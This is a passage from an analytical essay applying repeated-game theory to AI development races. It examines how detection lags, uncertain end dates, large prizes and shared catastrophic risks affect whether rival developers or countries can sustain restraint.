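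Google's return to the top also shows how hard it is to judge a rival from outside. For more than seven months, it released no proprietary model above its smaller "Flash" class. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the one it then introduced on September 30 scored 23 points more than its last large model and 12 more than its best Flash model. Anyone who had judged Google by its published models would have badly underestimated it. This is encouraging for a developer that has fallen behind, but it is a problem for an agreement that depends on each side knowing how fast the other is progressing.

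### How long is a round?

In AI development, unlike in the textbook game, a round has a length. It lasts as long as one side takes to notice the other's breach (the detection lag) and respond to it. Responding takes time because the side must move staff and computing power or get a decision from its government.

The length of a round determines how much a developer can gain by cheating. Suppose that racing produces progress k times as fast as restraint, and that the rival takes r months to notice and respond. By then the cheating developer is ahead by (k − 1)r months of progress, measured at the restrained pace. If a decisive advantage requires a head start of D months, a single breach is enough when

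(k − 1)r ≥ D.

Suppose D is 12 and racing is three times as fast as restraint. If a rival takes two months to respond, the other side gets four months ahead, and the rival may be able to catch up. If it takes six months, the other side gets 12 months ahead and the rival has lost. If AI took over the research and racing became 13 times as fast, the rival would have to respond in less than one month. So the same inspectors and agreement could work well for years and then become too slow, even if neither side's intentions changed.

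A final stage of AI development that lasts six months could therefore contain a dozen rounds or only one. If each side can respond within two weeks, it has about 12 opportunities to punish a breach before the end. Backward induction still applies if both sides know exactly when the end will come, but it needs 11 layers of knowledge about each other's rationality to reach the first of 12 rounds. If a response takes six months, each side in effect chooses only once, as in the single meeting.

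The AI Futures Project scenario illustrates how much could happen in a few months. Two American companies are one month behind the leader, and the top Chinese company is more than six months behind. Between September and early November 2027, the leader builds an AI that does AI research better than any human, China steals it, the two followers merge, and the US government orders the leader to shut its AI down. The government also begins to consider a joint pause with China, but it lacks the technology to verify one and has to start developing it. It doesn't detect the theft, so it never responds to what may be the most important move. The scenario shows that a short final stage can leave plenty of time for some responses and none for others, though it isn't evidence of how events would go.

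### Three ways the race could end

If one side dominates, the loser can no longer punish it, and the prize for racing is largest. This ending does the most harm to cooperation in earlier rounds.

A disaster that strikes everyone, such as a war or the loss of control over AI, would also prevent any later punishment. If the danger were the same whatever the developers did, it would only make the future count for less, as a lower δ does. If racing increases the danger, a developer that races also endangers itself, so restraint may be its better choice even in the last round. An intelligence explosion could lead to one developer dominating the others or to a disaster for everyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it would make loss of control more likely, and a developer that has lost control of its AI can't use it to dominate anyone.

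Progress could also level off with several developers about equal. Abraham and colleagues assume that AGI will arrive, but they suggest that later models include the possibility that it never does. They also suggest that a country might gain more by coming second, because it could benefit from the leader's efforts. In either case, the rivals would go on competing for customers, allies and military strength. A developer that cheated just before progress slowed could lose business partners or face retaliation for years, so the last big advance in AI wouldn't be the last round of the game.

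Developers have to choose before they know which of these ends is coming, so they act on what they expect. *Why AGI is not like climate change* observes that the prize for winning doesn't have to be real to drive a race, as long as decision-makers believe in it. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that foreign governments may become increasingly worried about a decisive advantage as AI improves, even if it remains deeply uncertain whether one is technically possible. A government that expects its rival to dominate it has little reason to protect their future relationship, even if AI would in fact have levelled off and left both able to compete.

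## What changes if nobody knows which round is the last?

In the five-round game, backward induction started from round 5 because both developers knew the game would end there. With AI, nobody knows which round will be the last. The next generation of models might give somebody a decisive advantage, or that might take ten more generations.

Suppose that neither A nor B knows which round is the last, but for each round they agree on the probability that it is, and each knows that they agree. Suppose also that the last round has the same payoffs as the others. (A much larger prize in the last round, or rivals with different information about when it comes, would raise separate problems.) The hazard rate, h, is the probability that the current round is the last, given that the game has reached it.

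### A steady chance of ending

If the hazard is the same in every round, a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth δ(1 − h) today. A discounts it by δ because it comes later, and gets it only if the game continues, which has a probability of 1 − h. A payoff of 1 two rounds away is worth δ²(1 − h)², and so on. So δ(1 − h) simply replaces δ in the earlier formulas. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it makes little mathematical difference whether a player discounts the future out of impatience or because it may not happen. The condition for restraint becomes

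δ(1 − h) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P),

and the right-hand side is 1/2 with the developers' payoffs.

If the developers are fully patient (δ = 1), they can sustain restraint at any hazard up to 50 percent per round. A hazard of 10 percent then has the same effect as a δ of 0.9 had in the endless game. If the developers are less patient, with a δ of 0.9, the highest tolerable hazard falls to about 44 percent.

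If every round has the same chance h of being the last, the game lasts 1/h rounds on average. Restraint is possible even when h is 50 percent and the average game lasts only two rounds, but not in a game known to last exactly 100 rounds. Restraint depends less on the number of rounds than on whether the developers always have something left to lose.

The more a developer gains by racing alone, the lower the hazard must be for cooperation to last. If racing alone yielded 10 instead of 5, the limit for fully patient developers would be 22 percent, and if it yielded 100, the limit would be about 2 percent.

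The hazard per round also depends on the length of a round, which is the time it takes to notice and answer a breach. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the end comes within a year, spread evenly over the year. If a round lasts a year, the hazard is 50 percent. It falls to 29 percent for a six-month round and 11 percent for a two-month round. Faster detection therefore makes cooperation easier to sustain under the same forecast.

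### A latest possible date

Uncertainty about which round is the last no longer helps cooperation if both developers know a date by which the game must be over. Suppose it lasts at most five rounds, with a 10 percent chance of stopping early after each of the first four. If the developers reach round 5, both race. In round 4, there is a 90 percent chance of a fifth round, in which both will race whatever they did in round 4. This adds the same 0.9 to every payoff in round 4, so racing is still better, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

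According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Gregory Kavka seems to have been the first to make this point, in 1983. Carroll (1987), in *Indefinite terminating points and the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, modeled it formally and questioned whether the cooperation found in endless games has much significance, since real relationships end. The encyclopedia gives the example of a shopkeeper, Jones, who can't make more than one sale a second and will live less than a thousand years, so he and his customer Smith can be sure they will never do business more than a trillion times.

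Becker and Cudd (1990), in *Indefinitely repeated games*, replied that Carroll's games are really finite, and proposed a model in which each round has some probability of being followed by another. According to the encyclopedia, the usual theory also assumes that the players know all these probabilities from the start. If Smith and Jones knew them and there was a latest possible sale, they would know today exactly when it would be, perhaps noon on June 10, 2030. People mean far less than this when they say that a relationship must end some day. A forecaster who gives AGI a 95 percent chance of arriving by 2060 isn't naming a latest date either, because that leaves a 5 percent chance that it won't have arrived by then.

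### A hazard that rises and stays high

Becker and Cudd also noticed that the induction can start without a latest possible date. Both sides only need to know that the chance of another round will become small and stay small. Suppose the developers are fully patient, and the chance that the current round is the last climbs from 10 to 90 percent over five rounds and then stays at 90.

| Round | Hazard | Chance that the game gets this far | A's expected later loss from racing first, if restraint would otherwise last |
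|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 3.9 |
| 2 | 30% | 90% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 50% | 63% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 70% | 32% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 90% | 9% | 0.2 |
| 6 and later | 90% | under 1% | 0.2 |

By racing first, A gains 2 at once and then loses 2 in each later round that takes place. The last column is therefore twice the average number of rounds still to come. Judging by these figures alone, A would hold back in rounds 1 and 2 and start racing in round 3. The hazard in round 3 is 50 percent, and A could keep holding back if it stayed at that level, but it is higher in later rounds.

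But A can't count on restraint lasting until then. From round 5 on, the best future for A is one in which it always races and B always holds back. That would give A 4 more per round than joint racing, but an average of only 0.11 rounds remain after the current one, so the total advantage is 0.44. Racing now gains A at least 1 whatever B does, more than it could lose later. So both developers race from round 5 on, regardless of what happened before. That leaves them no future cooperation to lose in round 4, so they race then too, and the same reasoning applies to rounds 3, 2 and 1. This happens even though no round is certain to be the last, and about one game in a million would reach round 10.

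A hazard that settled just above 50 percent would not have this effect with the developers' payoffs. It would rule out joint restraint in those later rounds, but the developers could still take turns, with A racing while B holds back and then the reverse. The one holding back would gain only 1 by cheating, so turn-taking can survive a constant hazard of up to 75 percent. Two AI companies are unlikely to agree to this, but as long as some form of cooperation remains possible later, the threat of losing it can support restraint earlier.

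Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, give an example in which everything depends on the size of the temptation. Each player gets 0 if both race and 2 if both hold back. If only one races, it gets x and the other gets −3. The chance of continuing to round t is

δₜ = 1/2 + γᵗ/2,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The hazard starts low if γ is close to 1, and rises towards 50 percent without ever reaching it.

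For a constant chance of continuing, the threshold in this game is (x − 2)/x. If x is 5, the threshold is 3/5. The chance of continuing eventually drops below that and stays there, so the only equilibrium is to race from the start, however slowly the hazard rises. If x is 4, the threshold is 1/2, and the chance of continuing is always higher. Benoît and Krishna report that almost any pattern of play, including permanent restraint, can then be an equilibrium if γ is large enough. Neither version has a last round, so an unlimited horizon isn't sufficient for cooperation. It isn't necessary either, because players can cooperate even when they know which round is last, if a single round has both a good and a bad equilibrium.

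The example also shows how much the induction requires. If γ is 0.99, the chance of continuing first drops below 3/5 around round 160, and the game has less than a one in a hundred billion billion chance of getting that far. Yet if x is 5, the theory predicts that both players will race in round 1 because of what they would do in those remote rounds. It's hard to believe that real developers would give up a valuable agreement for this reason. The induction also requires the hazard in every distant round to be common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly objects that Smith and Jones would each have to work out the exact day their future business stopped being worth protecting, and believe that the other had done so too. As with a known last round, the argument is stronger when the danger is close, as it is in the table above.

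### If the danger can pass

The induction also works only if the hazard stays high. Suppose that whenever the game survives a round with a 90 percent hazard, there is an even chance that the hazard falls permanently to 2 percent. If it does fall, the developers would have another 50 rounds ahead on average, and by racing first A would put 2 points at risk in each round, or 100 in total.

In round 5, the game has a one in ten chance of continuing and then a one in two chance of becoming safe. A's expected loss from racing is therefore 5.4, of which 5 comes from the case in which the game becomes safe and 0.4 from the case in which it continues with the hazard still at 90 percent. Working backwards gives losses of 2.2 in round 4, 2.1 in round 3, 2.9 in round 2 and 4.4 in round 1. Each loss exceeds the 2 that A would gain immediately by racing, so restraint can hold in every round, including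 those that are 90 percent likely to be the last.

Joint restraint requires a substantial chance of safety. If that chance were one in ten instead of one in two, A would lose only 1.3 by racing in round 5, and joint restraint would fail in that round.

For AI, this favourable case would begin with a dangerous period in which one developer might pull ahead for good. If nobody did, a long period would follow in which progress levelled off with several developers about equal. Developers who expected this sequence would have a reason to protect their relationship even during the dangerous period. They would have no such reason if they expected the hazard never to fall, with each advance at least as likely as the last to give somebody a decisive lead.

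### Chances that shrink towards zero

Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, studied an even less promising case, in which the chance of another round falls towards zero without reaching it. In the developers' game, which has two choices and one equilibrium, cooperation then fails, as in the table, because some developer can always gain at least 1 by dropping restraint, and all future rounds together are eventually worth less than that.

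The answer can be different if players can adjust their actions by small amounts. Suppose each developer chooses a degree of restraint, e, between 0 and 1. Restraint lowers the developer's own payoff by e² and raises its rival's by 2e. In a single meeting both would choose 0, although each would gain 1 if both chose full restraint.

Suppose both developers set their restraint, e, at 0.01. Each gives up 0.0001 and gains 0.02. A developer that cheats saves 0.0001 in this round but loses a net 0.0199 in the next, if there is one, so about a 0.5 percent chance of another round is enough to deter cheating. A tenth as much restraint would need only about a tenth of that chance. As another round becomes less likely, the developers can keep cooperating by holding back less, and they never have to stop completely.

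How much they can hold back today depends on how much they will hold back tomorrow. If w is the chance of a next round, today's e² can be at most about 2w times tomorrow's e. The square means that halving the restraint cuts the temptation to a quarter. When we take logarithms and repeat the step for each later round, the logarithm of w counts for half in the next round, a quarter in the one after that, and so on. This is the source of Bernheim and Dasgupta's condition, which Benoît and Krishna state as

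∑ 2⁻ᵗ ln δₜ > −∞,

where δₜ is the chance of continuing to round t and the sum runs over all rounds. If the condition fails, the players can only repeat the equilibrium of the single round.

The condition is easy to meet. It holds even if the chance of another round falls to a tenth of its previous value each time. It fails if each chance is the square of the one before, as in 1/2, 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256, because every term in the sum is then the same negative number. The result covers games with continuously adjustable actions, smoothly varying payoffs and a single equilibrium that leaves the players worse off than they could be, subject to some further technical conditions.

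AI developers can adjust many things by small amounts, such as the weeks they spend testing a model or the share of computing power they give to safety research, but other decisions, such as whether to publish a model's weights, are all or nothing. A rival would also have to notice when a developer gave up its last one percent of restraint, which seems unrealistic because developers can see so little of each other's work. And if a slight lead decided who won, payoffs wouldn't vary smoothly. So although the theorem is a good reason not to treat restraint as a yes-or-no choice, it gives only weak grounds for expecting much restraint near the end.

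### What forecasts imply about the hazard

Published AI forecasts give a rough idea of what developers might believe about the end, but they vary widely and predict technical milestones rather than a decisive advantage. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) put AGI in 2050. The panel defined AGI as AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. If we assume a constant hazard, that median implies about 3 percent a year.

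At the other extreme, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all think that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They changed their forecasts after METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

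Even the short forecast doesn't by itself rule out restraint. Suppose the final round had a 90 percent chance of coming during 2027, with a constant hazard through the year. If developers could detect and answer a breach within two months, the hazard per round would be 32 percent, below the 50 percent limit in the running example. If they needed six months, it would be 68 percent. If the temptation to defect were larger, though, even 32 percent could be too high.

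Restraint also depends on how the hazard changes over time, and a falling hazard can help sustain it. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave a 60 percent chance that AI able to replace a leading company's human programmers would arrive by January 2030, and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. This implies a hazard of roughly 24 percent a year until 2030 and 13 percent a year from then until 2035. In a discussion of its model, the AI Futures Project said that later arrival dates are more spread out partly because computing power and research staff will grow more slowly.

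But a forecast made today averages over many possible futures. The hazard falls if AI progress stalls, while developers would see it rise from one round to the next if AI visibly takes over more and more research. Halstead has already changed his forecast and is one of the forecasters who now expect the research milestone in 2027.

Such revisions are common. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the programming milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) found that most forecasters had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, and that superforecasters had been furthest off. The induction requires rivals to share a firm belief that the hazard will pass some critical level and stay there, and they are unlikely to do so when forecasts move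 this much. But the recent changes have mostly brought the expected end closer, which makes restraint harder to sustain even without the induction.

The AI Futures Project also assumes in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so the forecasts describe the hazard when everyone races. If restraint slows progress towards a decisive advantage, two developers that keep an agreement face a lower hazard in each round, and whether the agreement is worth keeping depends on that lower hazard.

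## Does uncertainty still help when the last round carries the main prize?

So far, the last round has had the same payoffs as any other. That would probably not be true of an AI race, because the last round would determine who gets the decisive advantage, which could be worth far more than everything before it.

When the last round carries the main prize, uncertainty about when it will come has two opposite effects. It encourages cooperation, because another round may follow in which a rival can punish a breach. But it also discourages cooperation, because any round could be the one that decides the prize. A developer therefore risks missing the prize whenever it holds back, whereas with a known date it could hold back in the early rounds without that risk.

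### A race with a prize at the end

Abraham and colleagues included both effects in the repeated version of their model, in which two countries choose their pace in every round until one of them has AGI. AGI arrives in each round with probability h. Otherwise, both countries earn something from ordinary AI progress and play again.

The model has several other quantities. The letters A and B stand for payoffs here, so the players are Country 1 and Country 2.

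| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Payoff to the country that gets AGI first | only the gap A − B matters |
| B | Payoff to the other country | |
| x | Chance that a restrained country gets AGI first if it arrives while the other is racing (less than one half) | 0.2 |
| c | Cost to each country if AGI arrives while at least one of them is racing | 0 or 10 |
| C | Payoff in a round without AGI if both show restraint | 3 |
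| D | The same if both race | 1 |
| F | The same for a country that races alone | 5 |
| E | The same for a country that shows restraint alone | 0 |

The cost c covers misuse of AGI, loss of control over it and war between great powers. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first.

Let V be the value to Country 1 of joint restraint until AGI arrives. With probability h it arrives now, and Country 1 expects (A + B)/2. Otherwise it gets C and is back where it started:

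V = h(A + B)/2 + (1 − h)(C + V).

Solving for V gives

V = (A + B)/2 + ((1 − h)/h)C.

The factor (1 − h)/h is the average number of rounds that will pass without AGI, including the current one. It is 9 if the hazard is 10 percent. In the same way, the value of joint racing until AGI arrives is

W = (A + B)/2 − c + ((1 − h)/h)D.

Now suppose that both countries follow grim trigger and Country 1 races. If AGI arrives in this round, Country 1 is first with probability 1 − x, so it expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. We can rewrite that as (A + B)/2 + (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c, where the middle term is what Country 1 gains from its better chance of winning. If AGI doesn't arrive, it gets F once, and then both race until the end. The breach is worth

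Y = h[(A + B)/2 + (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] + (1 − h)(F + W).

Restraint holds if V is greater than Y. After we substitute for W and cancel what appears on both sides, the condition is

c + ((1 − h)/h)(C − D) > h(0.5 − x)(A − B) + (1 − h)(F − D).

The left side contains what a breach puts at risk: the shared cost, and the difference between joint restraint and joint racing over all the rounds before AGI. The right side contains the improved chance at the prize, which counts only if AGI arrives now, and the one-off gain from racing alone, which counts only if it doesn't. E is missing because a country that cheats first never receives it, which is also why S was missing from the earlier formula.

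### How large a hazard can restraint survive?

With no prize gap and no shared cost, the condition reduces to h < (C − D)/(F − D), which gives the same 50 percent limit as before. To see what a prize does, write G for the gap A − B. With the example's numbers, multiplying by h and collecting terms gives

(0.3G − 4)h² + (6 − c)h − 2 < 0.

The highest hazard at which restraint can last is the positive solution of the corresponding equation.

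| Prize gap G | Shared cost c | Highest tolerable hazard per round | Average length of the game at that hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 2 rounds |
| 100 | 0 | 18.5% | 5.4 rounds |
| 1,000 | 0 | 7.3% | 14 rounds |
| 10,000 | 0 | 2.5% | 40 rounds |
| 100 | 10 | 36.5% | 2.7 rounds |

So uncertainty still helps. If both countries knew the date of AGI and the shared cost were zero, restraint would fail for every prize in the table. When the date is uncertain, restraint can hold, but it requires a much longer expected future than it would without the prize.

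The tolerable hazard falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the prize, because the hazard affects both sides of the comparison. When the hazard is small and the prize is large, the improved chance at the prize is worth about 0.3G × h, and the loss of later cooperation is about 2/h. Setting these equal gives h ≈ √(6.7/G). Halving the hazard halves the first quantity and doubles the second, so it offsets a prize four times as large. A prize ten times as large should cut the tolerable hazard by a factor of about 3.2, and the table shows a factor of 2.9 between gaps of 1,000 and 10,000. The rule is less accurate for smaller prizes, where the one-off gain from racing still matters.

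Shorter rounds help less here than they did without a prize. Suppose AGI has a 90 percent chance of arriving within a year, the prize gap is 100, there is no shared cost, and the payoffs of 3, 1 and 5 are for two-month rounds. The hazard per round is then 32 percent, far above the limit. If the countries could detect and answer a breach within one month, the hazard would fall to 17 percent, which is below the limit for two-month rounds. But halving the round also halves the ordinary payoffs and leaves the prize unchanged, so the limit falls to 14 percent and restraint still fails. With half-month rounds, the hazard is 9 percent and the limit is 11 percent, so restraint can hold.

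A shared cost of 10 doubles the tolerable hazard, even though it is well below the 30 that a country would gain, on average, by racing alone in a round in which AGI was certain to arrive. (If the cost were above 30, restraint could hold even in that round.) The effect is so large because grim trigger makes the cost certain after a breach. Both countries race until AGI arrives, and the model assumes that it eventually will. Each country is therefore partly threatening a disaster that would also hit itself, which gives both an even stronger reason to renegotiate. If they returned to restraint after a round or two, the breach would carry only a small chance of the shared cost and would be more tempting.

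A long wait for AGI protects restraint only if the countries can respond to each other. Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose a pace once and keep it until AGI arrives. With the example's payoffs, a longer wait then makes restraint harder to sustain, because a country that races alone collects 5 instead of 3 in every round and its rival never responds. With a gap of 100, restraint would require a shared cost above 38 at a hazard of 20 percent and above 68 at a hazard of 5 percent.

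### What if AGI gets closer?

The model assumes that the hazard is the same in every round, which is its most important limitation. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the hazard may rise as knowledge accumulates, but leave that case to later work. The earlier argument about rising hazards also applies here, and the prize makes it stronger.

Suppose the prize gap is 100, there is no shared cost, and the hazard rises from 5 to 60 percent over five rounds and then stays there.

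| Round | Hazard | Gain from racing first | Expected later loss, if restraint would otherwise last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 10% | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 20% | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 40% | 13.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 and later | 60% | 18.8 | 0.5 |

If the hazard stayed at 5 percent, a country that breached in round 1 would lose 36 in later rounds, and restraint would be easy to sustain. With the rising hazard, it would lose only 4.4. That still exceeds the 3.4 it would gain, but the comparison assumes that restraint would otherwise last, and it would not. From round 5 on, a country gains at least 18.4 by racing, whatever its rival does, and future punishment could take away no more than about 13. Both countries therefore race from then on, and restraint fails in each earlier round too, back to round 1, as before. Without the prize, developers could have sustained some cooperation at a 60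 percent hazard by taking turns to race, but the prize makes even that impossible.

A temporary danger can still make restraint possible if the prize isn't too large. Suppose the hazard is 60 percent for one round and then certain to fall permanently to 2 percent. A country that raced first in the dangerous round would gain 18.8 and lose an expected 39 later, so restraint could hold. If the prize gap were 1,000, the country would gain 181, and the same expected loss would not deter it.

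The model also assumes that racing affects who gets AGI but not when it arrives. If racing brings AGI closer, a breach also shortens the period of ordinary progress. Suppose the hazard doubles whenever at least one country races. With a gap of 100 and no shared cost, restraint can then hold if the hazard is at most 17 percent when no country races, which means 34 percent when any does. The limit is therefore higher than before when measured at the racing pace, as in the forecasts discussed earlier. But this improvement depends on the countries wanting more time before AGI. A government that expected enormous benefits from AGI might see the delay as a drawback.

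Another simplification may make restraint look easier than it is. In the model, a country's chance of being first depends only on how fast each country is moving in the round when AGI arrives. A country that raced for ten rounds and then slowed down would have no head start. The case for a decisive advantage rests on the opposite assumption, that a small early lead makes a larger one possible later.

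### When caring about the future makes rivals fight

*Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) showed that patience, which always helped cooperation in the endless game, can also harm it. In the paper's model of conflict over time, rivals waste more when they value the future more highly, when their resources can grow faster, when they start with more resources, and when conflict is more effective. In an AI race where AI speeds up its own development, resources could grow quickly, and conflict would also be highly effective if a lead became decisive.

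McBride and Skaperdas (2009) explain the mechanism in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*. Two rivals compete for a prize worth 100 in every round, and each must spend 30 a round on defense. If they settle, they split the prize and each keeps 20 a round. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning. The fight costs the winner another 30 but eliminates the loser, so from then on the winner collects 100 a round and spends nothing on defense.

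Let δ now be the chance of another round. Settling is worth 20/(1 − δ). Fighting is worth 50/(1 − δ) − 45, since each side expects half of the prize in every round and spends 30 on defence and, half the time, another 30 on the fight. If there is only one round, settling is worth 20 and fighting 5. At δ = 1/2, the values are 40 and 55, and at δ = 3/4 they are 80 and 155. Fighting is better whenever δ is above 1/3. The threat of future punishment can't deter fighting, because the loser is no longer there to carry it out.

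McBride and Skaperdas tested the prediction with 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who played for money. When the game was sure to end after one round, players chose to fight 27 percent of the time. That rose to 63 percent with a one-half chance of another round and 66 percent with a three-quarters chance. Either player could start a fight, so the share of pairs that settled fell from 51 percent to 8 percent. Each player chose only once per match, so nobody could build a record of restraint or respond to one. The experiment shows that people understand the value of eliminating a rival, but it doesn't test whether a long relationship could have made them hold back.

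The same effect appears in the model by Abraham and colleagues once we ask where the prize comes from. They treat the prize as a fixed sum that already includes future benefits. Suppose instead that the winner is 10 better off than the loser in every round from AGI's arrival on. The prize gap is then 10/(1 − δ), where δ is again the discount factor, and it grows as the countries become more patient. If we also discount the payoffs before AGI, and leave out the shared cost, the limits are as follows:

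| Discount factor δ | Prize gap | Highest tolerable hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 0% |
| 0.7 | 33 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 14% |
| 0.95 | 200 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 7% |

Patience helps cooperation up to a point, because an impatient country cares too little about punishment. Beyond that point, more patience makes cooperation harder, because it adds more weight to the winner's permanent advantage than to a punishment that ends when AGI arrives. Governments that care about the distant future may therefore find restraint harder than those that look only a few years ahead.

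Philip Root reaches a similarly pessimistic result about repetition in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. He extends the single-round game described earlier by adding "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Each addition makes the rivalry between the United States and China less stable. The prospects improve only when he adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology, which could give both countries a reason to cooperate on nonproliferation. The two RAND models therefore give different results on whether repetition helps. Repetition can support restraint in the model by Abraham and colleagues, but in that model nothing a country does before the last round weakens its rival.

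### When a single step decides the race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which early moves do carry over. Developers must complete a certain number of development steps to reach "AI supremacy" in some field. Those that follow safety precautions pay a cost and advance at normal speed. Those that ignore them advance s times as fast, but with probability p they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. Each step brings a small benefit, and finishing first brings a large prize.

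The size of the prize per step, compared with the ordinary benefits, matters most. In the main example, the prize is 10,000 and each step is worth 4. In a race of 100 steps, the prize comes to 100 per step and far outweighs the ordinary benefits. In a race of a million steps, it comes to only 0.01 per step, so developers care mainly about the ordinary benefits. With s at 1.5 and a 60 percent risk of a setback, unsafe development takes over in the short race and safe development takes over in the long one.

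For the short race, simple arithmetic gives the boundaries. Two safe developers share the prize. Two unsafe ones also share it, but they finish s times as fast and keep their gains with probability 1 − p. Both are better off being safe if s(1 − p) is below 1, or p > 1 − 1/s. For safe behaviour to spread, though, it must also do well against unsafe rivals. Suppose that a developer is equally likely to face either kind. If it is safe, it gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If it is unsafe, it gets the whole prize or half of it, in both cases multiplied by s(1 − p). Safety does better only if 3s(1 − p) is below 1, or

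p > 1 − 1/(3s).

When s is 1.5, everybody would be better off with safe development once the risk exceeds 33 percent, but developers choose it only above 78 percent. Between those figures they face a dilemma like that of the two countries. Below 33 percent, developers in the model do better by taking the risk, so a rule that enforced caution would make them worse off.

Han and colleagues also included developers that start safe and then copy their rival's previous move. In the short race, this reciprocity leaves both thresholds unchanged, although it normally does well in repeated games. A developer that responds only after its rival cheats is already behind, and the prize goes to whoever finishes first. Reciprocity matters more in the long race, where it does better than unconditional safety if outsiders rarely catch unsafe developers.

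The developers in this model imitate whatever has worked well rather than reasoning backwards from the end, so the model gives a separate reason to expect restraint to fail as the prize comes near. It may describe AI companies better than backward reasoning does, since they watch each other's successes closely. However, a population that keeps replaying the race has little in common with a handful of companies that may run it once.

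### When the rival is about to finish

In the most pessimistic of these models, only the last move remains. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two countries that could each deploy AGI now. Suppose that the winner takes everything. Let Z be the value of the prize, q the chance that the AGI is safe, I the cost of deploying it, and K the damage that each country suffers if it isn't safe. The country that deploys first expects

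qZ − (1 − q)K − I,

and the other expects −(1 − q)K. The damage term is the same in both, so it cancels when a country asks whether it would rather be first or second. Being first is better whenever Z is above I/q, however large K is.

For example, let q be one half, I be 10 and K be 200. A country would rather deploy than let its rival do so once the prize is worth more than 20, but deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 220. If K is 2,000, the first threshold stays at 20 and the second rises to 2,020. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike can expect to avoid war, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait.

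The result is even worse if each country thinks its own AGI is safer. Suppose a country believes its own AGI has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent. With K at 200, being first is worth an additional 20 because it prevents the rival's more dangerous attempt. That exceeds the cost of 10, so the country would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing to it. This added benefit grows with K, so a larger potential catastrophe gives the country more reason to rush.

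This is consistent with Abraham and colleagues' model for a country whose rival is already racing, although it seems to contradict their conclusion that a larger shared cost makes restraint easier. In their model, such a country bears the cost c whether it races or not, so c cancels there as well. The cost deters a country only if its rival is holding back, because only then can restraint prevent the disaster. Tan argues that this condition no longer holds once the race is under way, since each side takes the other's acceleration for granted.

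The result depends mostly on that assumption. In Tan's own model, safety improves with research time. The chance of a safe AGI after τ years is 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ measures how fast researchers learn. If λ is 0.2, that chance is 63 percent after five years and 86 percent after ten, so two countries that both waited would gain a lot. But the calculation that produces the cancellation compares only being first with being second when somebody is going to deploy. Because it covers only what happens after trust has broken down, it can't show that trust must break down.

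Uncertainty about the pace of AI progress doesn't affect Tan's thresholds, which depend only on the payoffs at the moment of deployment. Uncertainty about the rival's progress does matter, and Tan expects its effect to change during the race. While AGI is far away, not knowing how close the other side is pushes both to hurry, and reliable monitoring would let them slow down. Near the end, the same monitoring could make them rush, because a country that sees its rival about to finish might deploy an unsafe system first. Without monitoring, it wouldn't know when to act. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with an agreement to share the prize, since a country that was sure of half would have no reason to go first. Sharing would also help in the model by Abraham and colleagues, where cutting the prize gap from 100 to 10 raises the tolerable hazard from 18.5 to 35 percent.

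## What if rivals know different things about the end, or doubt each other's motives?

In the models so far, both developers either know when the end will be or share the same uncertainty about it, and each knows that the other cares only about its own payoff. Real developers know far more about their own unreleased systems than about anyone else's, and they can only guess at each other's motives. Backward induction requires common knowledge of the date and of rationality, so it might fail under either kind of ignorance.

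### Two private deadlines

Suppose developers A and B each receive a private number. The numbers differ by five, and the larger one is the true number of rounds. Each developer thinks the other's number is equally likely to be higher or lower than its own.

If A receives 20, it knows that the game will last either 20 or 25 rounds. But B may have received 25, and would then think that the game could last 30 rounds and that A may have received 30 and think it could last 35. Each developer knows a round by which the game must end, but no such round is common knowledge, so they have no agreed point from which to reason backwards.

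Suppose each developer holds back until the latest round its number allows, and races then or as soon as the other has raced. If A's number is 20 and B's is 25, both hold back for the first 24 of the 25 rounds. When play continues past round 20, A realises that the game will end in round 25. In round 24 A still prefers to hold back, because it gets 3 in that round and 5 in the next by racing while B holds back, whereas racing at once would bring 5 and then 1. In round 25, B thinks there is an even chance of five more rounds. If they come, holding back is worth 20 to B and racing 10. If they don't, A is racing and B loses only 1 by holding back. So neither gains by changing its plan.

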